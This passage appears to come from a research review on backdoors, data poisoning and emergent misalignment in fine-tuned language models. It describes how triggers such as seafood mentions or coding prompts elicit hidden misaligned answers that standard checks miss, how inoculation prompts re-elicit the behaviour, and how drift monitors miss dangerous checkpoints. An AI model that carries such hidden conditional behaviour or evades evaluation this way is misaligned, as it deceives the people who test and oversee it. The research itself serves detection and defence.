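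In real fine-tunes, however, the drift isn't zero without the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) measured the size of the drift at a middle layer in models that other researchers had trained on poisoned human preferences. Harmful requests without the trigger produced larger drifts than average text, and sometimes larger drifts than harmful requests with the trigger. The paper's explanation is that these models had learned safety behaviour and the backdoor together, and both changed the activations. A large drift on a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt contains a trigger.

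A backdoor may also leave traces in how a model represents harmful requests. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compared the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts, in Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning. Five backdoored adapters changed this direction much more than one adapter trained on a clean task, and measuring the change required no trigger. If the direction is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of prompts, shifting all activations equally would not change it, so fine-tuning must have shifted the two groups differently. But with only one clean adapter for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the change the backdoors caused.

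*LoRAScan* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a gate. It measures the output of a LoRA's first matrix, A, which for a rank-1 adapter is the gate value a·z. Across 75 backdoored adapters, the paper's measure of spikes in this output was consistently larger on prompts with the trigger than on clean ones. This shows that the adapters respond differently when the trigger is present, but not that the behaviour depends on that response.

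### A constant vector that reproduces a backdoor

Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor vector that acts at the last token of every prompt, yet the model makes the risky choice only when the trigger is present. Accuracy on new examples of the same kind averaged about 1.0 over four triggers. At the layer and token where the vector acts, the drift is the same with and without the trigger, so its constant share there is 1.

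The proposed explanation is that the vector changes what the last token attends to. Let q be the last token's query in some later layer, and let k_j be the key of token j. Attention depends on the scores q·k_j/√n, where n is the length of the keys. If steering adds a fixed vector δ to the query, the scores become

(q + δ)·k_j/√n.

Suppose δ points along the trigger's key k_t and is perpendicular to all the other keys. A prompt without the trigger has no key that matches δ, so its attention weights don't change. In a prompt with the trigger, the ratio of attention on the trigger to attention on everything else is multiplied by exp(δ·k_t/√n). If the trigger had 2 percent of the attention and the exponent is 4, its share rises to about 53 percent. The last token then takes in much more of the trigger's value vector. Wang and colleagues suggest that this value vector happens to align with the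 direction for risk, in which case the model would choose the risky option.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this account by activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. They took the last token's queries from the base model and put them into the steered model, from a chosen layer to the last. When they replaced the queries at every layer, the trigger stopped working, so the vector needs to change the queries. They call this preliminary evidence, and it leaves open whether the new queries attend to the trigger or to something else in the prompt. Measuring the attention on the trigger's tokens, and then removing only their values, would test the rest of the explanation.

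Similarly, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older type of language model, attention concentrates on the trigger's tokens and looks normal on clean inputs. But training could change the keys and values in those models, as well as the queries.

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studied networks whose weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. If the hidden layers are wide enough, such networks can approximate a very broad class of functions, including ones that depend on a trigger. That may take far more units than a real model has, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a vector can reproduce any particular backdoor.

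Wang and colleagues' result has two limits. First, on the harder test of whether the model could report that it had a backdoor, both the vector and the LoRA scored below the original model. Because the LoRA failed too, this isn't evidence that using a constant vector caused the failure, but it does limit the vector's success to examples like those in training. Second, Wang and colleagues didn't include the backdoor task when they compared the vectors a LoRA adds at different tokens. Their experiment therefore shows that a constant vector can produce the behaviour, but not that the backdoored LoRA worked by adding one.

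### Poisonous fish recipes

Conditional behaviour can also arise by accident, when harmful examples are part of a larger training set. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that would otherwise show emergent misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, and all the other recipes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the data.

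They then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. A judge model scored the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones and any that turned into recipes. These are the results they highlight for GPT-4o trained with 20 percent poisonous recipes:

| Question | Misaligned answers, sea version | Misaligned answers, ordinary version |
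|---|---|---|
| What to do when bored on a trip | 8.7% | 0% |
| How to make a quick buck | 4.3% | 0% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 1.4% | 0% |

The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Someone who checked it only with standard questions would have found nothing wrong.

The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any mixture, but the appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving them on several questions even when 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous. They became more common as that share rose. The condition therefore made misaligned answers much more likely, but they also occurred without it.

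### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

Another experiment mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations. The test used the same kind of open-ended questions, with or without a coding prompt. The coding prompt is a system prompt that tells the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

When 20 percent of the fine-tuning data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time under the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code. Other cues also triggered misaligned answers, such as a note that the user programs in Python. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, and in a version with bad security advice where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

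Increasing the share of insecure code in the mixture from 20 to 90 percent raised GPT-4o's average rate of misbehaviour under the coding prompt only from 22.3 to 25.0 percent. Training on the benign conversations probably penalises misbehaviour in ordinary chat but does little to penalise it in coding contexts, so it can remove the misbehaviour from chat and leave it in coding. If the benign conversations only diluted one general push toward misbehaviour, we would expect a much larger difference.

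On individual questions, training on more insecure code sometimes led to fewer misaligned answers. One question offered the model a single wish, and GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to it peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three mixtures. The confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

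This makes it hard to describe the mixtures as one behaviour that strengthens with the amount of bad data. It doesn't rule out a single direction, because a stronger push along the same direction can have a different effect on the answer. The scoring could also contribute, because the researchers excluded answers that consisted of substantial code. A model trained on more code might give more of these answers, which would change the set that remains.

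### Benign training afterwards

Developers can also train on benign data after the harmful data instead of mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues first trained models on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign conversations. More benign training reduced misalignment with and without the coding prompt.

After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without the prompt. Eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs give 2,400 answers, of which only about ten were misaligned with the prompt and about one without it. The misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even after about 43,000 benign conversations.

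Training GPT-4o on benign data after the bad code left far less conditional misalignment than mixing the two did. One possible reason is that a mixture keeps training the model on bad code until the end, while later benign training lets the behaviour fade. The two experiments also used different amounts of data, so they don't isolate the effect of order.

### Inoculation prompts

In inoculation prompting, a different kind of safeguard, developers train on the harmful examples with an added prompt that asks for the bad behaviour or excuses it. They leave that prompt out when people use the model. The prompt is meant to account for the bad behaviour, so that training changes the model's default behaviour less.

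Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This training suppressed the misalignment when the model had no system prompt, but the inoculation prompt brought it back. Some harmless prompts also brought it back, including one describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking". The same harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

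In a related dataset, users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. Earlier work found no broad misalignment in models trained on it. When the new test questions mentioned preparing material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3 percent of the time.

The most extreme results came from a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when the prompt has a certain format. Without inoculation, models said their name was Hitler in 31 percent of answers to the formatted question. Models inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely did so by default, but did so nearly every time when given that prompt. Instructions to do the opposite, such as never adopting unexpected characters, could also bring the persona back.

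However, some of these prompts have an effect even without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate from 31 to 69 percent in models that had never been inoculated, so inoculation can't be the only reason it works. An inoculation prompt about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century suppressed the persona more reliably, and only close paraphrases brought it back. How widely a trigger generalises evidently depends a good deal on its wording.

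### Why similar prompts bring the behaviour back

With inoculation, every training example contains the cue. Nothing in the data shows the model what to do without it, yet the behaviour still becomes conditional. The way gradient descent changes a weight matrix offers a partial explanation. Each simple training step adds a column g_i times a row z_i^T, where z_i is the activation that entered the matrix on that example and g_i is the push that reduced the loss. These steps add up to the same form as a lookup for facts, so on a new input z the matrix adds

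ΔWz = g_1(z_1·z) + g_2(z_2·z) + ….

Inputs whose activations resemble those from training receive more of the learned push. The formula is only approximate, because modern optimisers rescale the training steps and activations change during training. It also predicts some effect on ordinary prompts, because nearly all activations resemble each other to some degree.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters against five kinds of bad advice. Averaged over the five kinds, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1 percent with the inoculation prompt. They then tried many other system prompts and compared two predictors of how much misbehaviour each prompt would bring back. One was how close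 the model's activations just before answering were to their average on the training examples. The other was how similar the prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt, as measured by a separate model.

The activations predicted the misalignment rate better than the text did. Their rank correlation with it was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for the text. In a second experiment, where the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for the activations and slightly negative for the text.

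Kwon and colleagues picked the layer where activations predicted best, which may make these results look slightly stronger than they are. The results are also correlational, and they describe activations in the fine-tuned model rather than its drift from the base model. A constant vector could produce the same correlation if adding it made the frozen network misbehave only from certain starting activations.

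Adding contrast should help if its absence is part of the problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the inoculation prompt on most of the data but paired a clean 5 percent of examples with other prompts. On average over six experiments, this reduced how often the unwanted trait leaked out. Varied prompts worked better than a single neutral prompt, which increased leakage in an experiment on poetic style.

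### Training on the model's own answers

The inoculation experiments above trained each model on text it hadn't written. Dubiński and colleagues also tried on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself wrote under the inoculation prompt. If the prompt already makes the model give such answers, training on them should change the model less.

In the main version, the prompt told the model to answer trivia questions wrongly. The researchers discarded any answer containing a word beginning with "a", so that the model would still have something to learn from its own text. The table shows misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. The model answered these under the inoculation prompt for the trivia dataset and under a similar teaching prompt for the other two datasets.

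| Model | Training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | Bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

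On-policy data helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek considerably but made little difference to Qwen on trivia until a stricter filter made GPT-4.1's answers less like Qwen's own. Qwen's rates were then 11.5 percent with GPT-4.1's answers and 2.3 percent with its own. This suggests that how unfamiliar the text is to the model may matter more than who wrote it.

A further experiment ranked wrong answers from five models by how probable they were according to the model being trained. DeepSeek's misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2 percent with the most probable answers to 8.7 percent with the second least probable, then fell to 7.4 percent with the least probable. Qwen's rose from 2.7 to 15.8 percent over the first four ranks.

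Including written reasoning in the training data also had mixed effects. Adding reasoning to the same answers reduced DeepSeek's misalignment from 6.3 to 3.1 percent. Qwen still gave misaligned answers 17.0 percent of the time after training with reasoning. These experiments all used supervised training, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, where models also learn from their own answers.

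### From behaviour to activations

Dubiński and colleagues measured answers, not activations. They suggest that fine-tuning has an unconditional effect and a conditional one, and that the safeguards mostly reduce the unconditional effect. This resembles the split between the constant and input-dependent parts of the drift, but it isn't the same split, because a constant drift can have a conditional effect.

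A coding prompt and a constant steering vector might each be too weak to cause misbehaviour alone but strong enough together. Wang and colleagues' backdoor vector shows that attention can also make a constant vector's effect depend on context.

The fish recipes may be harder to explain this way. The base model presumably already connects insecure code with coding, but it has less reason to connect fishing trips with malice. A constant vector would have to exploit a connection the base model happens to have, or make later layers attend to words about the sea. The fine-tune could plausibly have built a gate instead, but the study doesn't establish that any of these models needs an input-dependent update.

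To test whether a constant vector is enough, researchers could repeat the fine-tune on the insecure-code mixture, using a model with public weights, and collect test questions in pairs, with and without the coding prompt. Half of the test set should contain the coding prompt, because a set with very few such cases would hardly penalise a vector that ignored it. Researchers would then train constant vectors at several layers, and a LoRA of equal size, to imitate the fine-tuned model on both halves. The vectors would have to act at the same token positions with or without the coding prompt. If they reproduced the high rate of the learned behaviour with the prompt and the low rate without it, a constant would be enough. If they raised both rates or neither, while the LoRA got both right, that would be strong evidence that the behaviour needs an input-dependent update.

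Researchers could test what the fine-tune itself does by averaging over prompts with and without the cue, as in the test for the gates of a rank-1 update. If the model still misbehaved only with the cue, the fine-tune would be working through constants. If the model behaved the same with and without the cue, the condition would lie in the update.

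## How do adapter rank and full fine-tuning change the result?

How much a training method restricts weight changes may affect whether a fine-tune learns a general shift or a change tied to certain inputs. A rank-1 LoRA can write in only one direction at each matrix it modifies, so it does best with a direction that helps on many examples at once. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so a model trained on insecure code could learn to write it without changing its other behaviour. If so, we would expect a single vector to describe a low-rank adapter better than a fully fine-tuned model, even if both learned from the same data.

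### Insecure code under two training methods

Drake and Eberstadt compared training methods on the same data. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. They trained some models with a rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers and others with full fine-tuning, each for one pass over the data. They then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, usually 100 times each. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model rated it coherent but badly aligned. The percentages are shares of all answers, including incoherent ones.

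The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.41 percent of the time after LoRA and 0.34 percent after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 1.84 and 0.06 percent. Compared with controls trained on secure code, LoRA raised the instruction-tuned model's rate by 3.31 points (95 percent interval 0.84 to 6.28), and full fine-tuning raised it by 0.16 points, with an interval that includes zero. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning held across four training seeds. Across the learning rates and numbers of training passes tested, at most 1.6 percent of the fully fine-tuned model's coherent prose answers were misaligned.

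Full fine-tuning also made the model answer many ordinary questions with code, which this test can hardly score as misaligned. To check whether that explained the low rate, Drake and Eberstadt asked a fully fine-tuned coding model from the same family to reason step by step before answering. The share of its answers in prose rose from 26 to about 90 percent, and misaligned answers stayed at or below 1.8 percent of the coherent prose answers. Still, none of the eight questions contained a coding cue, so the test could not have found the kind of misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues saw only under a coding prompt.

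Drake and Eberstadt also compared activations. They defined a misalignment direction as the mean difference between misaligned and aligned answers from LoRA models that had become misaligned, then measured its cosine with each model's average drift on a fixed set of prompts. The cosine was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning, against roughly 0 for random directions. So full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the misalignment direction, which no LoRA did.

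Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model backward along the direction, with an average cosine of −0.065 over four seeds, compared with −0.073 for insecure code. The backward movement therefore has little to do with whether the code was secure. Movement toward the direction is more informative, because under LoRA it appeared with insecure code but not with secure code. The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning also somewhat favours LoRA, since the direction came from LoRA models.

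In all four instruction-tuned models (secure or insecure code, LoRA or full fine-tuning), the average drift pointed mostly back toward the base model, with a cosine of 0.75 to 0.80. That direction accounts for 56 to 64 percent of the average drift's squared length (the cosine squared), while the misalignment direction accounts for at most 3 percent. Drake and Eberstadt use this to reject the idea that emergent misalignment is simply the loss of earlier alignment training. The fully fine-tuned models moved as far back toward the base model as any, yet they stayed well behaved.

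### The rank ladder

Among the LoRA fine-tunes, misalignment fell as rank rose. The table shows one training run at each rank on the 32-billion-parameter model, with 800 answers per run.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

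Rank 32 produced half as much misalignment as rank 1, even though it changed the model by a similar amount. The average drift was 88 units long at rank 1 and about 79 at rank 32, where the length is estimated from the reported projection and cosine. The model also wrote insecure code more often at rank 64 than at rank 1 (5.4 versus 1.4 percent), though the rates at the ranks in between were noisy.

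One run per rank is weak evidence for a smooth trend. The rank-32 run in this series gave 5.1 percent, compared with 3.41 percent in the main comparison, and one other LoRA seed produced a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers. With that much variation, the differences between neighbouring ranks could be due to chance. The drop from about 83 misaligned answers at rank 1 to about 10 at rank 64 is less likely to be.

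The effect of rank also depends on the model's size. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Gemma 2 27B, from a different family, wrote insecure code about twice as often as its control, but its misalignment rate was only 1.7 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for the control. The finding therefore applies to one large Qwen model, and low rank alone doesn't produce emergent misalignment.

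### Borrowing a direction or building a solution

Drake and Eberstadt explain the contrast by what is easiest to learn. A careless or malicious programmer is more likely to write insecure code than a careful one. If the model already has a direction for that kind of character, a small push along it makes every training answer slightly more probable, but also changes answers about everything else. A larger update can learn the particular coding habit, which makes the general push unnecessary. Consistent with this, pushing the model along the direction lowered its training loss on insecure code before training but barely affected the loss after full fine-tuning.

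The borrowed direction would produce drift much like a steering vector's, while the local solution's drift would depend on whether the input is a coding request. The study reports only averages over prompts, so it doesn't measure that difference.

Several other explanations would predict the same behaviour, and Drake and Eberstadt tested three of them.

Full fine-tuning may avoid misalignment only because its updates are so large. To test this, the researchers shrank the updates by adding a penalty of λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the current weights and θ₀ the initial weights. Misalignment stayed between 0.12 and 1.12 percent at every penalty strength. But the weakest penalty cut insecure code from 9.9 to 1.1 percent, and stronger ones cut it to zero. A model that doesn't learn the task doesn't need to use an existing direction for it, so this test is weak evidence about small updates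 that do teach the task.

Eight checkpoints, starting at step 11, showed no sign that the model used the misalignment direction early in training and discarded it later. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75 percent, compared with a high of 0.88 percent in the secure-code control. The researchers also split the final update into perpendicular pieces, as Cai and colleagues did with reinforcement learning, and kept only the largest. The resulting drift had a cosine of −0.12 with the misalignment direction, compared with −0.08 for both 32 pieces and the full update. If later changes had hidden an early use of the direction, one of these reduced updates should have produced a positive cosine.

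The third possibility is that insecure code is too mild to misalign a fully fine-tuned model. Drake and Eberstadt took four datasets, had the training answers rated for how openly harmful they were, then fully fine-tuned models on each dataset.

| Training data | Rated openness of harm | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% |
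| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 6.4% |

Insecure code is the mildest, but among the other three datasets, the more openly harmful ones produced less misalignment, so openness of harm can't be the whole explanation.

The remaining explanation is that misalignment depends on both the capacity of the update and the "distance" from the training task to general misalignment. On this account, medical advice is near, so learning it leads to misalignment under any method, while code is far, so learning it does so only when the update has little capacity. This fits the results partly because it was devised to fit them. The one direct geometric measure of distance barely separated the medical data from the code data. Earlier work also found that full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that code is nearer to misalignment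 in that model, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its activations to check. Unless someone measures distance independently, almost any exception can be explained by assuming a different distance.

### Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice

Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate was 21.25 percent for the base model and 22.12 percent for the instruction-tuned one, while models trained on good medical advice stayed at about 1 percent. At 7 billion parameters the rate was about 24 percent. These rates were high enough for Drake and Eberstadt to run experiments on reducing and restoring misalignment, which the insecure-code models showed too little of to test.

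They first truncated the update, keeping only the R largest components at each matrix. Misalignment rose steadily with R and came close to the full update's rate at R = 256. Under a strict one-vector account, a few components should have been enough to reach that rate. The same truncation had no effect on the good-advice model.

That conclusion holds for the weights but not necessarily for the activations. Suppose two pieces of the update add (1, 1) and (1, −1) to the activations, and the first axis is the direction that matters for misalignment. The pieces are perpendicular, but keeping one moves the activations by 1 along that axis and keeping both moves them by 2. Misalignment could therefore grow with R because each piece adds more of the same vector. Scaling the truncated updates to the size of the full one, as Cai and colleagues did, would help separate strength from direction.

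Removing the direction from the finished model is a better test. At each chosen layer, the researchers replaced an activation h with

h − (h·v)v,

where v is the misalignment direction of that same medical model, scaled to length 1. This takes out everything along v, whether it is constant or varies with the input. In the most effective band of layers, it cut misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent without making answers less coherent. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22 percent, and removing the direction from the insecure-code models didn't remove the behaviour either.

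If the misalignment had depended on v alone, removing v should have reduced the rate to about 1 percent. Sampling noise in v probably doesn't explain the remaining misalignment, because directions computed from separate halves of the answers agreed almost perfectly. But a difference of averages may not be the direction that matters most, as Meral and colleagues found when their averaged vectors for text rendering pointed the wrong way. Removing v at every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1 percent, but coherence suffered, so it's unclear how much of the extra reduction was specific to misalignment. The experiment used one fine-tuned model.

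Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the misalignment direction from its activations throughout training. Surprisingly, this raised misalignment from 24.2 to 49.7 percent, averaged over three seeds. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave 15.5 to 19.4 percent, no higher than ordinary training.

Removing the direction after training reduced misalignment, but pushing against it during training doubled the misalignment rate. This counts against the simplest one-direction account, in which the data adds a fixed amount of one vector and an opposite vector cancels it, because the timing of the cancelling shouldn't matter on that account. The model's final position depends on how training responds to the push.

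The response may still have needed only one direction. Suppose a coordinate of 5 along v fits the medical data best, so ordinary training takes the model to 5. If steering subtracts 4 on every training pass, the weights have to supply 9 to reach the same place, and the model sits at 9 once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt propose this kind of compensation and point out that it mirrors the preventative steering of Chen and colleagues, who added a trait's vector during training so that the weights had to supply less of it.

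The same arithmetic weakens another of their arguments. Steering toward the direction during training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than random steering, and they conclude that steering along the direction can't produce the behaviour. But when steering supplies the shift during training, the model has less of it to learn. The experiment also used the 7-billion-parameter model, which insecure code hardly misaligns anyway.

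### One misalignment direction or several?

If training on different harmful data always used the same direction, one vector could at least describe the misaligned part of many fine-tunes. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt built a misalignment direction from models trained on each of the four datasets and compared the directions. How similar they appeared depended heavily on the measure of similarity.

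Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two unrelated vectors can have a high cosine similarity because both have large components along a high-variation direction. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If activations typically vary three times as much along the first axis as along the second, dividing the first entries by 3 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.

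Whitening lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Code and medical advice had the highest whitened cosine, 0.27, and the other pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Retraining on the same insecure code with new seeds gave directions with whitened cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so the low values aren't just variation between runs. Each dataset's direction seems to be largely its own, with a small shared part.

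*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports much more sharing. Nadaf looked for the directions in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, first after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one that said the speaker was cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. For each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf extracted four main directions from many such differences.

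The subspaces for different domains had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale where 1 means identical and two random subspaces would score 0.00078. The scale uses squared cosines, so 0.513 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.7. Writing style overlapped even more between domains, at 0.801, so high overlap isn't specific to misalignment. However, the shared reckless-speaker directions lay mostly outside the shared style directions.

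The two studies measured different things, so the gap between 0.7 and 0.27 isn't necessarily a contradiction. Nadaf's overlap uses unwhitened activations, and Drake and Eberstadt's unwhitened cosine of 0.57 isn't far below it. Nadaf also applied the same reckless-or-cautious contrast in every domain, which makes a shared direction more likely. Drake and Eberstadt compared answers from differently trained models, so their directions can include features peculiar to each dataset.

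Nadaf added a fixed direction from the shared structure to the untouched model and raised the strength in steps. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of responses stayed coherent. A LoRA fine-tuned on bad advice reached 27.7 percent, and random vectors of equal length had no effect. Drake and Eberstadt found a much smaller increase when they added their insecure-code direction to a related model that had not been fine-tuned on insecure code. The rate was 2.83 percent, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions.

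A constant vector can produce broad misalignment, but the LoRA itself may not work that way. Removing Nadaf's subspace from the finished LoRA model eliminated only 36 percent of its misalignment (95 percent interval 17 to 52 percent). The corresponding figure for Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned medical model was about 54 percent. Neither experiment supports the view that LoRA misalignment depends on one direction while full fine-tuning spreads it over many.

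Removing the subspace throughout training had a far stronger effect, cutting misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5 percent. Steering against the direction during training had instead made things worse, but changes to the weights can offset steering and cannot offset projection. If a model learns to add cv, subtracting a fixed αv leaves (c − α)v, and a larger c makes up the difference. Projection leaves nothing along v, however large c becomes, so increasing c does not reduce the training loss.

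Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-32 LoRA on insecure code and projected out their direction during training. This lowered misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, though the model still wrote insecure code. Projecting out a random direction lowered misalignment only to 4.4 percent.

In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, the model no longer learned the narrow task. The share of bad advice it gave in its training domain fell from 90 percent to zero. The projection may have removed something specific to misalignment, or it may have left the model unable to play a reckless adviser at all. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

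Nadaf also trained the matrices that write to the residual stream while blocking any change that would write along the subspace. Misalignment was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the block. Evidently, weights can move a model in a direction without writing along it themselves, because later layers can turn one kind of change into another.

### Seven traits in four smaller models

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, which covers Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, seems to contradict the idea that the training method changes the direction of drift. But its cosines compare lists of seven projections onto traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, not the full drifts.

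LoRA and full fine-tuning produced drifts in nearly the same direction on two harmful datasets, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice. The cosines between them were at least 0.91, with a median of 0.98. A separate experiment on sycophancy, insecure code and bad medical advice found that direction was also stable across LoRA ranks, with a pooled cosine of 0.98 between ranks 4 and 16 and 0.94 between ranks 16 and 128. Misalignment grew with rank, from 7 percent at rank 4 to 23 percent at rank 16 and 29 percent at rank 128. The rank experiment used one seed for each combination of model, dataset and rank, while the full fine-tuning experiment used three.

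The two studies differ in nearly every part of the set-up.

| | Single-direction study | Seven-trait study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 32B | Four models, 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Data for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning | 6,000 examples of insecure code | 1,000 examples of harmful advice |
| Matrices that LoRA adapts | All linear layers | Attention queries and values |
| Drift compared with | One misalignment direction | Seven trait directions together |
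| Misalignment as rank rises | 10.4% to 1.3%, ranks 1 to 64 | 7% to 29%, ranks 4 to 128 |
| Misalignment after full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 17 to 37% |

The last row is the easiest to reconcile. Harmful advice misaligned the fully fine-tuned models in both studies, and Drake and Eberstadt's 22 percent for medical advice falls within the other study's range of 17 to 37 percent. Insecure code is the exception, and the comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning on smaller models didn't include it.

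The cosines also conflict less than they appear to. A list of seven numbers is a coarse summary, and two random lists of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.4 in magnitude, compared with about 0.014 for two random drifts with 5,120 entries. Fine-tuning on harmless material also moved models in much the same direction. For Llama and Gemma, drift from training on school mathematics problems pointed almost exactly the same way in this seven-number space as drift from bad medical advice, and differed only in length. Agreement between methods could therefore reflect the general effects of fine-tuning.

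Such a summary can hide a difference in the small component that changes the behaviour, as Drake and Eberstadt's numbers show. Each drift can be described by two cosines, one with the direction from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and one with the misalignment direction. These are (−0.75, +0.11) for the LoRA trained on insecure code and (−0.80, −0.10) for the fully fine-tuned model. The cosine between these two pairs is about 0.96, even though the misalignment coordinates have opposite signs.

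The opposite effects of rank are harder to explain. Undertraining is one plausible reason, since a rank-4 LoRA that adapts only queries and values may not have learned much from 1,000 examples. Most of the increase came between ranks 4 and 16, and for Mistral the rate didn't rise after rank 16. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rank-1 adapter moved the activations as far as the rank-32 adapter did, so extra rank could change the kind of solution rather than its strength.

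The data probably matters too. Under the distance account, more capacity should help a model avoid misalignment only when the task is far from misalignment, and two of the three datasets in the smaller models' rank experiment were not code. But the account doesn't clearly predict that more rank should increase misalignment on nearby data, and Drake and Eberstadt didn't train a LoRA on medical advice. Nadaf trained LoRAs on insecure code at 14 billion parameters. These models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, no more often than models trained on the same code presented as teaching material. This fits Drake and Eberstadt's finding that misalignment stayed flat as rank increased at that size.

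The amount and timing of the drift can differ between LoRA and full fine-tuning even where its direction is stable. In the seven-trait study, full fine-tuning reached its final distance along the main axis within 10 steps, while LoRA took about 60. A monitor with a drift threshold calibrated on LoRA runs still ranked fully fine-tuned checkpoints well, but at that threshold it missed about 22 percent of the dangerous ones.

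## When does projecting training data mispredict the result?

Projection-based prediction gives a dataset one average score per trait. Treating that score as a forecast of behaviour involves four assumptions:

- The trait direction captures the behaviour that training will change.
- The examples push the model in a consistent way, so their average describes them.
- Training moves the model where the examples push it.
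- The change appears to the same degree in every context.

### Two datasets with the same score

The average can mislead even when the direction is perfect. Suppose every example in dataset A scores +1. In dataset B, 20 percent of the examples score +5 and share a cue, such as a mention of fish, and the rest score 0. Dataset B's average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, so both datasets get the same forecast.

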